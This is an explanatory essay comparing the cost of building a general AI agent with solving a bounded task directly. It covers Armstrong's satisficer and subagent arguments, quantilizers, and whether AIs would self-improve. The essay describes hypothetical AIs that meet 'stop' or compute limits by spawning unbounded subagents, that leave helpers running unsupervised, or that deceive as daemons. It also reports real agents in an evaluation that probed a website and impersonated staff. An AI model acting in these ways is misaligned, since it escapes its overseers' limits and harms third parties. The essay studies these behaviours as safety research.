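# Is it cheaper to build a general AI agent or to solve a bounded task directly?

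## The question and how the costs are counted

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing a step, taking it, observing the result and then choosing the next. A coding agent, for example, reads a program, changes a line, runs the tests and tries something else if they fail. Most agents today run on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply. A general agent can take on many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each one.

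Writers on AI safety have long asked what a very capable system would do with a small, harmless request, such as making a fixed number of paperclips. One argument is that a capable planner would compare many ways of meeting the request, some of which involve getting help. An AI agent is an unusually flexible form of help because it works without breaks, can run in many copies, and can deal with obstacles that nobody foresaw. The plan with the best prospects may therefore include making an agent, even though nobody asked for one. The worry is that the agent may keep going after the request has been met, and that the person who made the request may not know the agent exists.

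Most harmless requests are bounded tasks, meaning tasks with a definite end and a test for completion, such as fixing one bug or proving one theorem. A bounded task often has a direct solution, which is a method made for that task that involves no new agent, such as a purchase, a single answer from a model or a fixed program. The objection is that a general agent takes so much computing power, time and engineering effort that one bounded task will rarely justify the expense.

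How much weight this objection carries depends partly on the planner. A maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected score on its goal. If the goal leaves out money and computing power, expense deters a maximiser only where the spending reduces something the goal needs. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected score passes a set threshold. It may well settle for the cheap direct solution, though nothing in the definition makes it consider that solution first. The objection is strongest for planners, human or artificial, who have to pay for what they use. For them the question is which option costs less, and that can't be calculated until it is clear what "building an agent" means.

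### Training, assembling and starting a copy

The most expensive way to build an agent is to train a new AI model from data and computing power. Developers seldom publish what this costs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from the company xAI, cost $490 million. The group estimated that training took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 and multiplied that by a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second calculation, which spread the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and added electricity, gave the same median. This agreement is weaker support for the estimate than it seems, because both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred largely from xAI's often vague public statements.

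The figure also understates what a newcomer would have to spend, because it covers only the final training run. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the full development cost of a few older models, including GPT-4. Pay for research staff made up 29–49% of the total, hardware 47–67% and energy 2–6%. A newcomer would also have to pay for the experiments that come before the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that final runs took 9.6% of research computing at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. If xAI's spending had similar proportions, the research computing behind Grok 4 would have cost about $2 billion to $5 billion. This is a rough extrapolation from three companies, and some of that research will also have served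 other models.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, and Cottier and colleagues expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. In July 2026, the most expensive run with a published estimate was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, according to a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* that uses Epoch AI's database. The database covers only some models, so more expensive runs may well have taken place.

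Hardly anyone who wants an agent has to train a model, though. Assembling means making an agent from an existing model by adding instructions, tools and a loop that calls the model repeatedly. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) similarly defines an agent as a program that takes a question and calls a language model to answer it. The up-front cost is some hours of programming or, if another AI system designs the agent, the price of the model calls used to propose and test candidates. The worked example below uses an up-front cost of $300.

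The price of each call an agent makes to a model includes part of the cost of training that model. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), the AI developer Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion in revenue, so customers' payments more than covered its computing, including training. A user who pays a few cents for a call pays a small part of the cost of a model that millions of others also pay for. Adding the $490 million training cost to that user's costs would therefore count training twice.

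A running agent can start a subagent, which is another copy of itself or a different agent, to do part of its task. Starting one takes little more than a written instruction, so the up-front cost is close to zero and nearly all the expense comes from the work itself. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) assumes that a representative agent task uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments by which providers charge). At illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, one attempt costs 60 cents.

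The costs range from 60 cents to $490 million, a factor of about 800 million. The cost objection can therefore be very strong against a plan to train a model, debatable against a plan to assemble an agent, and very weak when a running agent calls a helper.

An agent that is cheap to start may still be expensive to run. Quartz (2026) reports a finding from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab that agents working on code use 1,000 times more tokens than ordinary code reasoning and chat. An agent may run for hours, start subagents and call the model dozens of times before it produces a result. Hardware also limits the number of agents. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. Each agent uses capacity that could go to other work.

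### Cost per success and the break-even point

Three quantities describe any method, whether agent or direct solution. The fixed cost, F, is the one-time cost of design, training or programming before the first task. The running cost, c, is the cost of each attempt. The success rate, p, is the share of attempts that give a correct result.

Fixed costs aside, *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) measures a language model by the expected cost of getting one correct answer to a problem. If each attempt costs c on average and has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the first success takes 1/p attempts and costs c/p on average. Erol and colleagues run a model repeatedly on the same problem and record how often it succeeds. They multiply the tokens used per attempt by the provider's price, add any charges for outside tools, and divide by the success rate. A method that never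 succeeds has an infinite cost per success. So that at least one option has a finite cost, they include a human expert, whom they assume to be almost always right and whose cost is pay for the time the problem takes.

Erol and colleagues' results show why price per attempt is a poor guide to the cost of a correct answer. On sums of two-digit numbers, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost about 0.005 cents per correct answer, while OpenAI's more expensive reasoning model o1 cost about 2 cents, some 400 times as much. But on problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest for school students, the small model cost $15.33 per problem and o1 cost $2.85. Both figures allow for using a human expert wherever that was cheaper. These models are old by now, but the pattern does not depend on them. Erol and colleagues also tried having a model revise its own work, or answer several times and take a majority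 vote, but the small gains in accuracy rarely justified the cost of the extra calls.

An agent that someone has to build adds F to the bill. El and colleagues write the total cost of using a newly designed agent on n examples as the fixed design cost plus n times the cost per example, and ask how many examples it takes before the agent becomes cheaper per correct answer. (In their own experiments the answer was about 15,000 on two sets of questions and never on the others.) With one attempt at each of n tasks, the agent costs F + n·c and can expect n·p successes, so

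cost per success = (F + n·c) / (n·p).

This separates into F/(n·p), which shrinks as the tasks mount up, and c/p, which does not. A direct method with no fixed cost has a cost per success of c_direct/p_direct at every n. The break-even point, written n*, is the number of tasks at which the option with the higher fixed cost becomes the cheaper one. Setting the two costs per success equal gives

F/(n*·p) + c/p = c_direct/p_direct,

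and therefore

n* = (F/p) / (c_direct/p_direct − c/p).

The denominator is what the agent saves on each success once it has been built. If this saving is zero or negative, there is no break-even point, because repeated use will never recover the design cost.

An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive the result is to the agent's success rate. The direct method costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds half the time, so each success costs $0.20. The agent costs $300 to design and $0.12 per attempt. If it succeeds 75% of the time, its running cost per success is $0.16, which saves $0.04. The design cost divided by the success rate, F/p, is $400, and dividing that by the saving puts the break-even point at 10,000 tasks. At that point, the agent has cost $300 plus $1,200 and produced 7,500 successes, which would also cost $1,500 by the direct method. If the agent succeeds only 58% of the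 time, it never breaks even, because each success costs nearly $0.21 even excluding design.

| Agent's success rate | Running cost per success | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | $0.207 | none |
| 60% | $0.200 | none |
| 61% | $0.197 | 150,000 tasks |
| 75% | $0.160 | 10,000 tasks |
| 90% | $0.133 | 5,000 tasks |

One percentage point is the difference between an agent that never pays for itself and one that does so after 150,000 tasks. That difference is hard to detect by testing an agent on a few hundred examples.

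For a single task, the objection looks as strong as its supporters suppose. One success from the 75% agent has an expected cost of about $300, including retries, and nearly all of that is design. The direct method costs 20 cents. If the task called for a new model and the $300 became $490 million, the break-even point would rise to roughly 16 billion tasks. If F is zero, as it is for a subagent, there is no break-even point, because whichever method has the lower running cost per success is cheaper from the first task onwards.

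The objection also depends on a working direct method. If p_direct is zero, the direct method's cost per success is infinite, and any agent with some chance of succeeding beats it at n = 1. The alternative is then to hire a human expert or leave the task undone, and neither costs as little as 20 cents. Long projects raise a related difficulty, since one bounded task may contain thousands of smaller ones, so n can be large even when the project is counted as a single task.

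One assumption behind these sums is that a failed attempt reveals nothing about the next. PitchBook points out that in practice failures go together, because a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again, so 1/p understates the number of retries. A 50% success rate could mean that every task has an even chance of success, or that half the tasks always succeed and the other half always fail. Over a large batch with one attempt each, the cost per success is the same in both cases. But someone who needs one particular task done wastes money on retries if that task is one that always fails.

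The other assumption is that prices stay constant. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Cheaper calls do not necessarily favour agents, even though agents make many of them. If the running costs of both methods in the example fall by 47% but the design still costs $300, because a programmer's time has not become cheaper, the saving per success also falls by 47% and the break-even point rises from 10,000 tasks to nearly 19,000. If the design cost also consists of model calls, it falls at the same rate and the break-even point does not change.

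### Variety and repetition

So far n has counted tasks of one kind, but the case for a general agent usually rests on its ability to do many kinds. Variety is the number of kinds of task, and repetition is how often the same kind recurs. Someone who expects 10,000 tasks might face one kind 10,000 times or 10,000 kinds once each, and the two situations call for different purchases.

Suppose there are k kinds of task, each done n times. One option is a single general agent with fixed cost F_agent and running cost c_agent. The other is a dedicated tool for every kind, each with fixed cost F_tool and running cost c_tool. Assume equal success rates, so that they drop out of the comparison. The agent costs F_agent + k·n·c_agent in total, and the tools cost k·(F_tool + n·c_tool). The agent is cheaper when

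k > F_agent / (F_tool + n·(c_tool − c_agent)),

provided that the denominator is positive. The denominator is what the agent saves on each further kind of task: the price of a tool that nobody has to build, adjusted for the difference in running costs. If it is zero or negative, the tools win however many kinds there are.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent costs $1,000,000 to build and $6 per task to run, while a tool for each kind of task costs $20,000 to build and $1 per task to run. If each kind of task comes up 1,000 times, the agent saves the $20,000 cost of building a tool but costs $5,000 more to run. The net saving is $15,000 per kind, so the agent is cheaper overall if there are at least 67 kinds of task. If each kind comes up 3,000 times, the net saving falls to $5,000 and the agent needs 201 kinds. At 4,000 or more repetitions, the agent is never cheaper, because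 its extra running costs equal or exceed the cost of building the tool.

Whether repetition favors an agent therefore depends on the alternative. An agent needs repeated use to recover its design cost when the alternative is a direct method with no fixed cost. If the alternative is a set of dedicated tools that are cheaper to run, the agent needs a variety of tasks to be worthwhile, and repetition favors the tools. If the agent is cheaper to run than the tools, repetition favors the agent in this comparison too. Much disagreement over whether agents are worth their cost probably comes from people having different comparisons in mind.

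The formula also works against the cost objection when the general agent already exists and its user pays only by the task. F_agent is then zero, and only the dedicated tool has a fixed cost to recover. With the same running costs, the agent is cheaper for every kind of task that comes up fewer than 4,000 times, even if there is only one such kind. Someone with a one-off request and access to a general agent may therefore spend less by giving it the request than by building a dedicated tool.

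### Delay, checking and harm

These sums leave out anything that does not appear on a provider's invoice, most obviously delay. A purchase or a single answer is available at once, while assembling an agent takes hours or days, and training a model takes far longer. If existing computing capacity is too small, the wait is longer still, since Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Few harmless requests can wait that long. Even when a task can wait, delay weakens the case for building, because Roodman's figures imply that whatever a builder sets out to match may cost a thirteenth as much a year later.

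Somebody also has to check the work. El and colleagues note that their kind of calculation suits areas with strong verifiers, meaning reliable and preferably automatic tests of whether an answer is right. A mathematical proof can have such a test, but a research memo has to be read by a person. Better models have not removed the need for checking. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tried six models, including the leading Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for employees.

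The cost of checking results can favor either method. If checking any attempt by either method costs $0.02, the break-even point for the agent that succeeds 75% of the time falls from 10,000 tasks to 7,500, because the less reliable direct method produces more failures to check. But an agent's output is often longer and harder to follow than a single answer, so it may cost more to check. If checking costs $0.05 per attempt for the agent and still $0.02 for the direct method, the break-even point rises to 30,000 tasks, and if the agent's checking cost reaches $0.06, there is no break-even point.

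Harm is the hardest cost to estimate. In principle, the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage is added to the running cost of each attempt. The 75% agent costs only 3 cents per attempt less than its break-even cost, and a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $3,000 in damage would use up that margin. An ordinary trial would not reveal a risk that small. El and colleagues also warn that agents designed by other AI systems are difficult to audit or control before deployment.

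The damage may also fall on someone else. In October 2026, AI agents in a safety evaluation involving another organisation, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. They reached no private data, but Epoch AI had to deal with the incident even though it was not running the evaluation. An operator that counts only its own bills will leave such costs out, and so will a planner whose goal doesn't include them. Either may then judge an agent cheaper than the direct solution when it is more expensive with everyone's costs included.

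## Nine paperclips and one pink car: limited goals given to a capable planner

In several thought experiments, a capable planner with a very small goal has to choose a plan. Most date from 2011 to 2017 and contain no measurements. They rely on definitions and on one recurring claim, that making an agent can be the easy way to get a small job done. Whether that is true depends largely on what the planner counts against a plan.

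### Nine paperclips

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, described a satisficer whose score is the number of paperclips it makes and whose threshold is an expected score of nine. A 90% chance of having made ten paperclips is enough for it. The attraction of the design is that such an agent has no reason to turn the universe into paperclips, or to count the ones it has over and over again. But Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to change its own program may not remain one. With U for the number of paperclips and E for the expected value, his claim is that

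E(U, given an agent that maximises U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U).

The reason is that a satisficer sometimes makes a different decision from an otherwise identical maximiser, and can then expect fewer paperclips. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents punish an agent for being a maximiser.) So if the satisficer has some strategy S that meets its threshold, it can also meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the maximiser to carry out S. His *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) explains that a satisficer may make any choice that a maximiser would make, as well as some that a maximiser may not.

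This shows only that the conversion is allowed. To argue that it is also likely, Armstrong adds the premise that if S is complicated and changing oneself is simple, then changing oneself takes less effort.

Nine paperclips are a poor example of this, because S is to buy a box of paperclips, and a planner that looks for the easiest acceptable plan will do that. Even where S is complicated, the maximiser still has to work it out and carry it out, so converting moves the effort to the maximiser without saving any. The conversion itself takes little effort, but a maximiser that always prefers more paperclips has no limit on the effort it spends afterwards. Converting looks easy only to a planner that ignores this later effort.

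A commenter called BruceyB found a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to reach its threshold. Sally the Satisficer, who also needs an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she turns those down. Sally can't turn them down, because nine meets her threshold, so before the toss she expects ½·8 + ½·9 = 8.5 paperclips, which is less than she needs. A maximiser would turn down the nine, and so expects ½·8 + ½·10 = 9. Sally can therefore reach her threshold by rewriting herself as a maximiser before the toss.

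The arithmetic is right, but Sally needs to convert into a maximiser only if her threshold is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. She already meets any lower threshold, and even a maximiser would miss a higher one. If the threshold is exactly 9, converting also can't use up any paperclips, because losing even a hundredth of one would leave her expecting 8.99.

A simpler remedy is for Sally to resolve to refuse the first offer, which would help her as much as adopting a new decision rule. Other commenters made the more general point that a satisficer can choose a strategy of refusing if it chooses a complete strategy in advance instead of judging each move separately. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer would already behave as a maximiser. One reply was that it would still differ from a maximiser when several strategies meet the threshold, because it would choose between them using its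 old tie-breaking rule. That seems right, and many strategies do meet the threshold for most small requests.

### One pink car

Part of the trouble is that Armstrong's satisficer applies its threshold to an average. One chance in 10^100 of making 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of ten, so the satisficer would accept that gamble and almost certainly end up with nothing. A commenter suggested capping the count at nine before taking the average. An agent with this cap would reject the gamble. It would also gain nothing from a tenth paperclip, so Sally would have no reason to convert.

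Capping a goal does not necessarily limit the effort an AI puts into it, however. *Mild optimization*, an article on Arbital, a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI alignment, supposes that someone asks a very capable AI to paint one car pink. The AI's score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. The AI still has no clear point at which to stop, because it can never be certain that the car is pink, and a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success ranks above one with a 0.999 chance. If a slightly better plan is always available for slightly more energy, the AI has a reason to use all the energy it can get. Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about a goal of making exactly one million paperclips, where the AI keeps counting in case it has miscounted.

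Making an agent to guard the paintwork, or to check it, is one way to buy another decimal place. Whether it is worth the money depends on V, the value of the finished task in dollars. Building the agent is worthwhile only if

(p_agent − p_direct)·V > C_agent − C_direct,

where p is the chance that a route completes the task and C is the full cost of that route. If the pink car is worth $1,000 and the agent raises the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999, the left-hand side is 0.0009 × $1,000, or 90 cents. Even a perfect agent could add only $1, because the direct method fails just once in 1,000 attempts.

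Ninety cents is far too little to pay for a new model or a newly assembled agent, but it may be enough for a subagent. The table uses the costs from the previous section and assumes that the direct method costs 10 cents. It leaves out the two more expensive agents' running costs, which are small by comparison.

| What the planner builds | Extra cost | Task value needed if success rises from 0.999 to 0.9999 | Task value needed if success rises from 0.5 to 0.9 |
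|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent | $0.50 | $556 | $1.25 |
| Assembled agent | $300 | about $333,000 | $750 |
| Newly trained model | $490 million | about $544 billion | about $1.2 billion |

Whether an agent is worth its cost depends heavily on how reliable the direct method is. If the direct method nearly always works, only a very cheap helper is worth building, but if it fails half the time, assembling an agent pays for itself on a single task worth $1,000.

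This all assumes the planner's goal includes the cost. If it doesn't, the right-hand side of the condition is zero and any gain is enough, even one in the twentieth decimal place. A spending limit is only a partial substitute. A planner with a budget of $1,000 can't train a model, but it treats that budget as free and will spend $300 on an agent for a gain worth 90 cents. A cost term can also fail if someone sets V too high. If a pink car is valued at $1 billion, the same small gain would be worth $900,000.

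One commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post thought that a satisficer should be defined as an agent that maximises p − c, where p is, in this example, the number of paperclips and c is the cost of the optimisation, including the calculation itself. The agent stops when one more paperclip, or one more round of checking, costs as much as it adds. It has no reason to become a maximiser that ignores cost, since that would lower its score. Others replied that it is already a maximiser with a more complicated goal, but that is a dispute about words, as Armstrong said of a similar exchange. The cost objection needs only that such an agent obeys the condition above. It may still build another agent, but only when the expected gain covers the cost.

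A threshold gives a different result. Arbital describes an AI that may carry out any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of producing a pink car. The direct method qualifies at 0.999 and the agent at 0.9999, as would a plan that devoted a galaxy to the job. The condition above doesn't affect the choice, because all plans that meet the threshold are equally acceptable, however far they exceed it and whatever resources they use. The choice depends on how the planner breaks ties. A planner that takes the first acceptable plan it finds, or picks one at random, could choose any of them, while one that picks the plan using the fewest resources will paint the car.

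In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong adds an upper limit, describing an agent that keeps its expected score between two bounds, say nine and eleven paperclips. The agent can't simply make a maximiser, because that would usually push the expected score over the upper bound. But Armstrong notes that it can get round the limit by mixing an extreme plan with a useless one. If a maximiser would make a million paperclips, an agent that starts it with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and otherwise does nothing, has an expected score of ten and is within its bounds. So neither a lower nor an upper limit on the score can replace a penalty on the plan itself.

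### The planner as its own best resource

A planner that only gives advice might seem safer. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had distinguished tools from agents. A tool works out which action would score best and explains it to people, who decide what to do, while an agent carries out the action itself. Armstrong replied in *Tools versus agents* (2012) and refined one part of that reply in *Tools want to become agents* (2014).

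Armstrong supposes that someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources its controller has, such as energy, money and social influence. The best plan uses these resources most effectively and efficiently. But the AI is also one of the controller's resources, and it may be far more capable than any of the others. Armstrong therefore concludes that, for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan, which might involve copying the software into an agent or might lead the controller to consult the AI so often that the AI is in charge in practice.

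Unlike the 2011 argument, this one takes economy into account. The effort of building the AI is a weak objection to it because the AI already exists. The effort of using an agent is a better objection. An agent that has to obtain nine paperclips must still buy them, so turning the tool into an agent adds a step to a task that the controller could finish in a minute. Armstrong allowed for this in an earlier post, where he wrote that tools seem very effective for problems such as finding a route between two towns, and that agents are much more useful for complex plans involving research and experiments. Under the 2014 post, he told a sceptic that he could construct a toy case in which the tool's best plan is to become an agent, and that the question was how far the case generalised. The argument therefore doesn't support a claim as broad as "almost any goal".

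The argument is stronger when the plan has to change along the way. *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), another of Armstrong's posts, gives an example. Clippy, an AI, has the goal of getting a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door permanently seals the others. Clippy is about to go to sleep, but it can first program a robot to open a door. A few seconds after it falls asleep, someone will announce the right door. A robot that picks at random has a 1% chance of getting the paperclip, while one that listens to the announcement is certain to get it. If the paperclip were worth $1,000, the ability to react to new information would be worth $990, compared with 90 cents for the extra decimal place in the pink car example.

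But a short program that recognises a number and opens the matching door could react to the announcement without being a general agent. Armstrong then adds a human guard who tries to keep the robot away from the doors. A robot with a neutron bomb needs no skill to deal with the guard, and one with a cannon needs only to aim, but an unarmed robot has to bargain with or trick the guard in conversation. Each obstacle that Clippy can't foresee makes a fixed program less likely to succeed and a general agent more valuable. Uncertainty strengthens the case for an agent most when the planner doesn't know what kind of difficulty will arise. If it lacks only the details, a simple program that waits for them is usually cheaper.

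### "Do it and stop"

Armstrong's readers also objected that a bounded task has an end. One commenter argued that an AI told to do X and stop can't obey by creating an agent that keeps pursuing X, because that agent won't stop. Armstrong answered that stopping the current program is different from making sure that the AI's hardware and software have little effect afterwards. A tool would instead be told to "suggest a plan and stop", and it could follow that instruction by suggesting a plan to build an agent that never stops.

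The commenter is right if "stop" covers everything the AI has set in motion, and Armstrong is right if it covers only the AI itself. The wider reading protects people better but is much harder to program. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong notes that an AI with a motive to shut itself down may not have one to shut down its subagents. He also found it almost impossible to define a subagent, which might be a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. Anyone who writes a definition has to worry about helpers that fall just outside it.

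The same gap affects limits on effort. Armstrong points out that an AI told to achieve X within a certain number of computing cycles can comply by creating a subagent that pursues X without the limit, as long as creating it takes few enough cycles. Arbital's article suggests that a sufficiently advanced human intelligence would likewise get lazy at some point and start building an artificial general intelligence, because that is easier and takes only a bounded amount of effort.

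A lazy planner counts only its own effort. Suppose that painting the car takes 100 units of the planner's effort, while designing an agent takes 10 and the agent then uses 10,000. The planner compares 10 with 100 and builds the agent. If it also counted the agent's effort, it would compare 10,010 with 100 and paint the car. A penalty on effort can therefore encourage a planner to build agents if it omits the effort those agents use. Arbital's proposed remedy is to count any optimising that the AI starts elsewhere as part of its own. An ordinary invoice does some of this without defining a subagent, since a provider charges for every call, whichever agent makes it. The invoice leaves out whatever a subagent obtains from somebody else.

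### An agent that pursues something else

A new agent may also fail to do what its builder intended. Tyler, a commenter on the 2011 post, thought that building a "minion" to gather as many resources as it can is often a simple and effective way to reach a limited goal. Once the satisficer has what it needs, the minion may carry on unsupervised unless somebody has taken care to prevent it. Tyler saw this as the actual problem, rather than satisficers wanting to become maximisers.

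As with other kinds of harm, the builder can allow for this by adding an expected loss to the condition:

(p_agent − p_direct)·V > (C_agent − C_direct) + q·L,

where q is the probability that the agent pursues something else and L is what the builder loses if it does. For the pink car, the subagent brought a gain of 90 cents at an extra cost of 50 cents, which leaves 40 cents to cover the risk. If a disobedient subagent could do $1,000 worth of damage, the builder should start it only if the chance of disobedience is below 1 in 2,500. If it could do $1 million worth, the limit is 1 in 2.5 million.

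But L includes only losses that matter to the builder. If the builder's whole goal is one pink car, it loses nothing when an agent paints the car and then wrecks the neighbourhood. Tyler's minion is dangerous because its maker's goal has been met, so its maker has no reason to switch it off. A builder with such a narrow goal still has to worry that the agent will neglect the car. Suppose the 0.9999 success rate assumes an obedient agent, and a disobedient one leaves the car unpainted. The true success rate is then 0.9999·(1 − q), which drops below the direct method's 0.999 once q exceeds about 1 in 1,100. A small risk of disobedience can therefore deter even a maximiser that doesn't care how much money or computing power it uses from building the agent.

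Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that capable AIs would take this risk seriously. He applies the usual reasons for humans to fear advanced AI to an AI considering whether to build a more capable one. In his simplest example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and the steel collector begins to dismantle the hardware its maker runs on. Giving both systems the same goal doesn't necessarily help, because if each scores points only for paperclips it makes itself, they compete for the same metal.

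Salib argues that even AIs trained on the same score may end up with different goals, because training can instil a goal that only correlated with the score. An AI that earned its rewards by bending wire into paperclips may come to value bending. Its successor, trained on the same score, may discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to value casting. The first AI would then see the successor as wasting metal. Salib supports this with an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

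He then asks in what order an AI would acquire three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a successor with different goals, and making sure that a successor shares its goals. Of the six possible orders, he thinks the most likely is recognising the danger, then self-improvement, then control over the successor's goals. An AI that developed in this order would know how to build a stronger AI but would decline to do so until it could do it safely. Salib predicts that progress would pause at roughly human level, at least if the AIs had a say.

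For the prediction to hold, the AI must see the danger and also judge that q·L outweighs the gain. Salib's own comparison with humans gives some reason to doubt that it would, since people understand the danger and build stronger AI anyway. He attributes this partly to competition and thinks that AIs might coordinate better. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues the opposite, that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, since greater intelligence helps with almost any aim. Neither side gives a number for the gain or the loss. The gain is tiny when the goal is one pink car, so Salib's argument is more convincing there than for an ambitious goal that the AI can't reach without improving itself.

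Salib's argument also applies much more strongly to training than to cheaper ways of making an agent. Training creates new goals, and according to Salib nobody can yet read a trained network's goals, which are spread across billions of parameters. This also weakens Armstrong's premise that changing oneself is simple, because no single line of code in a trained network sets the limit at nine. An exact copy starts with the same goals as the original, but Salib replies that copies may still compete if each values only its own output, and that large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended. Critics answered that an AI could delete each copy as soon as its job was done, which would remove much of the risk for a short task. The expected loss is therefore likely to be largest for a newly trained model, which is already the most expensive agent to build, and smallest for a short-lived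 copy, which is the cheapest.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) uses an earlier economic model to reach a more selective conclusion, that an AI that makes paperclips would seek help with research but not with gaining power. The model has no property rights, so any agent can seize everything that weaker agents own. The paperclip AI starts with no power. By assumption, it can improve itself only by switching on specialist AIs, and it can gain power only through a specialist in gaining power. It never switches on that specialist, which would become stronger than it and take all its resources, leaving it with no paperclips instead of some. It does switch on research specialists, because they cannot seize anything and it can withhold resources from them.

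In the condition above, q·L is ruinous for the power specialist and zero for the researcher. In this model, a planner therefore has a reason to avoid power specialists but not helpers in general. Gans acknowledges that the result fails if an AI can keep its original goal while improving itself without creating a separate agent. Salib calls the model's assumptions contestable and tries to do without them.

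### Quantilizers

All of these restraints require someone to estimate costs or risks in advance. A quantilizer is a design meant to avoid extreme plans even when those estimates are wrong. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced it as the work of Jessica Taylor, a researcher there. She was concerned that a goal may leave out things its designers care about, as when an AI told to make money on the stock market ignores whether it causes a crash.

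A quantilizer starts with a list of plans and the probability of each in some ordinary course of events, such as what people usually do when they want a car painted. It ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the top 1%, say, and picks one at random in proportion to the original probabilities. No plan can become more than 100 times as likely as it was originally. If one in a million ordinary attempts to get a car painted involves building a powerful AI, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% will do so at most once in 10,000 attempts. A maximiser would do it every time if that plan had the highest score, and a satisficer might do it whenever the plan passed the threshold. The key idea, according to Arbital's article, is that a quantilizer isn't indifferent between building a more powerful optimiser and doing the job mildly.

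The same rule limits average spending without measuring it, even if the goal doesn't mention money. If ordinary plans cost $200 on average, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% will spend at most 100 times as much on average, or $20,000. That is a loose limit for one car. Drawing from the top 10% would reduce it to $2,000 but also lower the expected score.

The protection depends on the starting list. Where people or programs already start agents routinely, building an agent is an ordinary plan and a quantilizer will often choose it. Arbital also notes that the design may fall short where good results are very improbable to begin with, as they are for many hard problems. No one has yet established a way to build a quantilizer, and a reply in a newsletter from the research organisation Forethought calls how to train one an open problem.

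## The smallest circuit and the universal search program: what generality costs in mathematics

Armstrong's thought experiments take the resources each plan requires for granted. Two mathematical models define these requirements exactly. The smallest-circuit model counts the parts of a finished program but not the work of finding it, while universal search counts the time needed both to find a program and to run it. Neither model measures money, but both allow a comparison between a general method and one made for a single job.

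### Cutting the reasoner out

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes one or two bits (0 or 1) and outputs one bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Signals run from the circuit's input to its output without loops, so each gate operates once per input, and the number of gates measures both the circuit's size and the work it does. Adding two binary numbers takes about five gates per digit.

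The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", a reasoner with its own aims that does the task well only because doing so serves those aims. A search for an algorithm that made good predictions in the past may turn up a reasoner that has worked out that only good predictors survive. If someone then relies on it under different conditions, it may have a motive to predict badly.

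Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task is free of daemons, meaning reasoners with their own agendas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a circuit uses 1,000,000 gates to make predictions and another 50,000 to work out whether predicting well serves its aims. If the answer is "yes" for every input the problem covers, a circuit with "yes" wired in makes the same predictions with 1,000,000 gates, and it can never decide to predict badly. If this reasoning holds in general, a daemon never does a fixed job with the fewest possible gates.

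The choice of measure matters because a very short program can describe an enormous search, which may contain goal-directed reasoners. Christiano was fairly sure that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours short programs and ignores how long they run. Researchers call such a built-in preference a prior. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) distinguishes a simplicity prior, which favours programs with a short description, from a speed prior, which favours programs that finish in few steps. It also distinguishes both from priors on a circuit's size and on its depth, the length of its longest chain of gates.

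Christiano's intuition is harder to prove than it looks. The obvious way to prove it would be to give a procedure that turns any circuit containing a daemon into a smaller one that still solves the problem. But cryptographic methods can scramble a circuit so that no efficient procedure can tell which gates compute the predictions and which determine whether to output them. No efficient procedure can then shrink every such circuit. The conjecture could still be true, because a smaller circuit can exist even if nobody has a practical way to find it.

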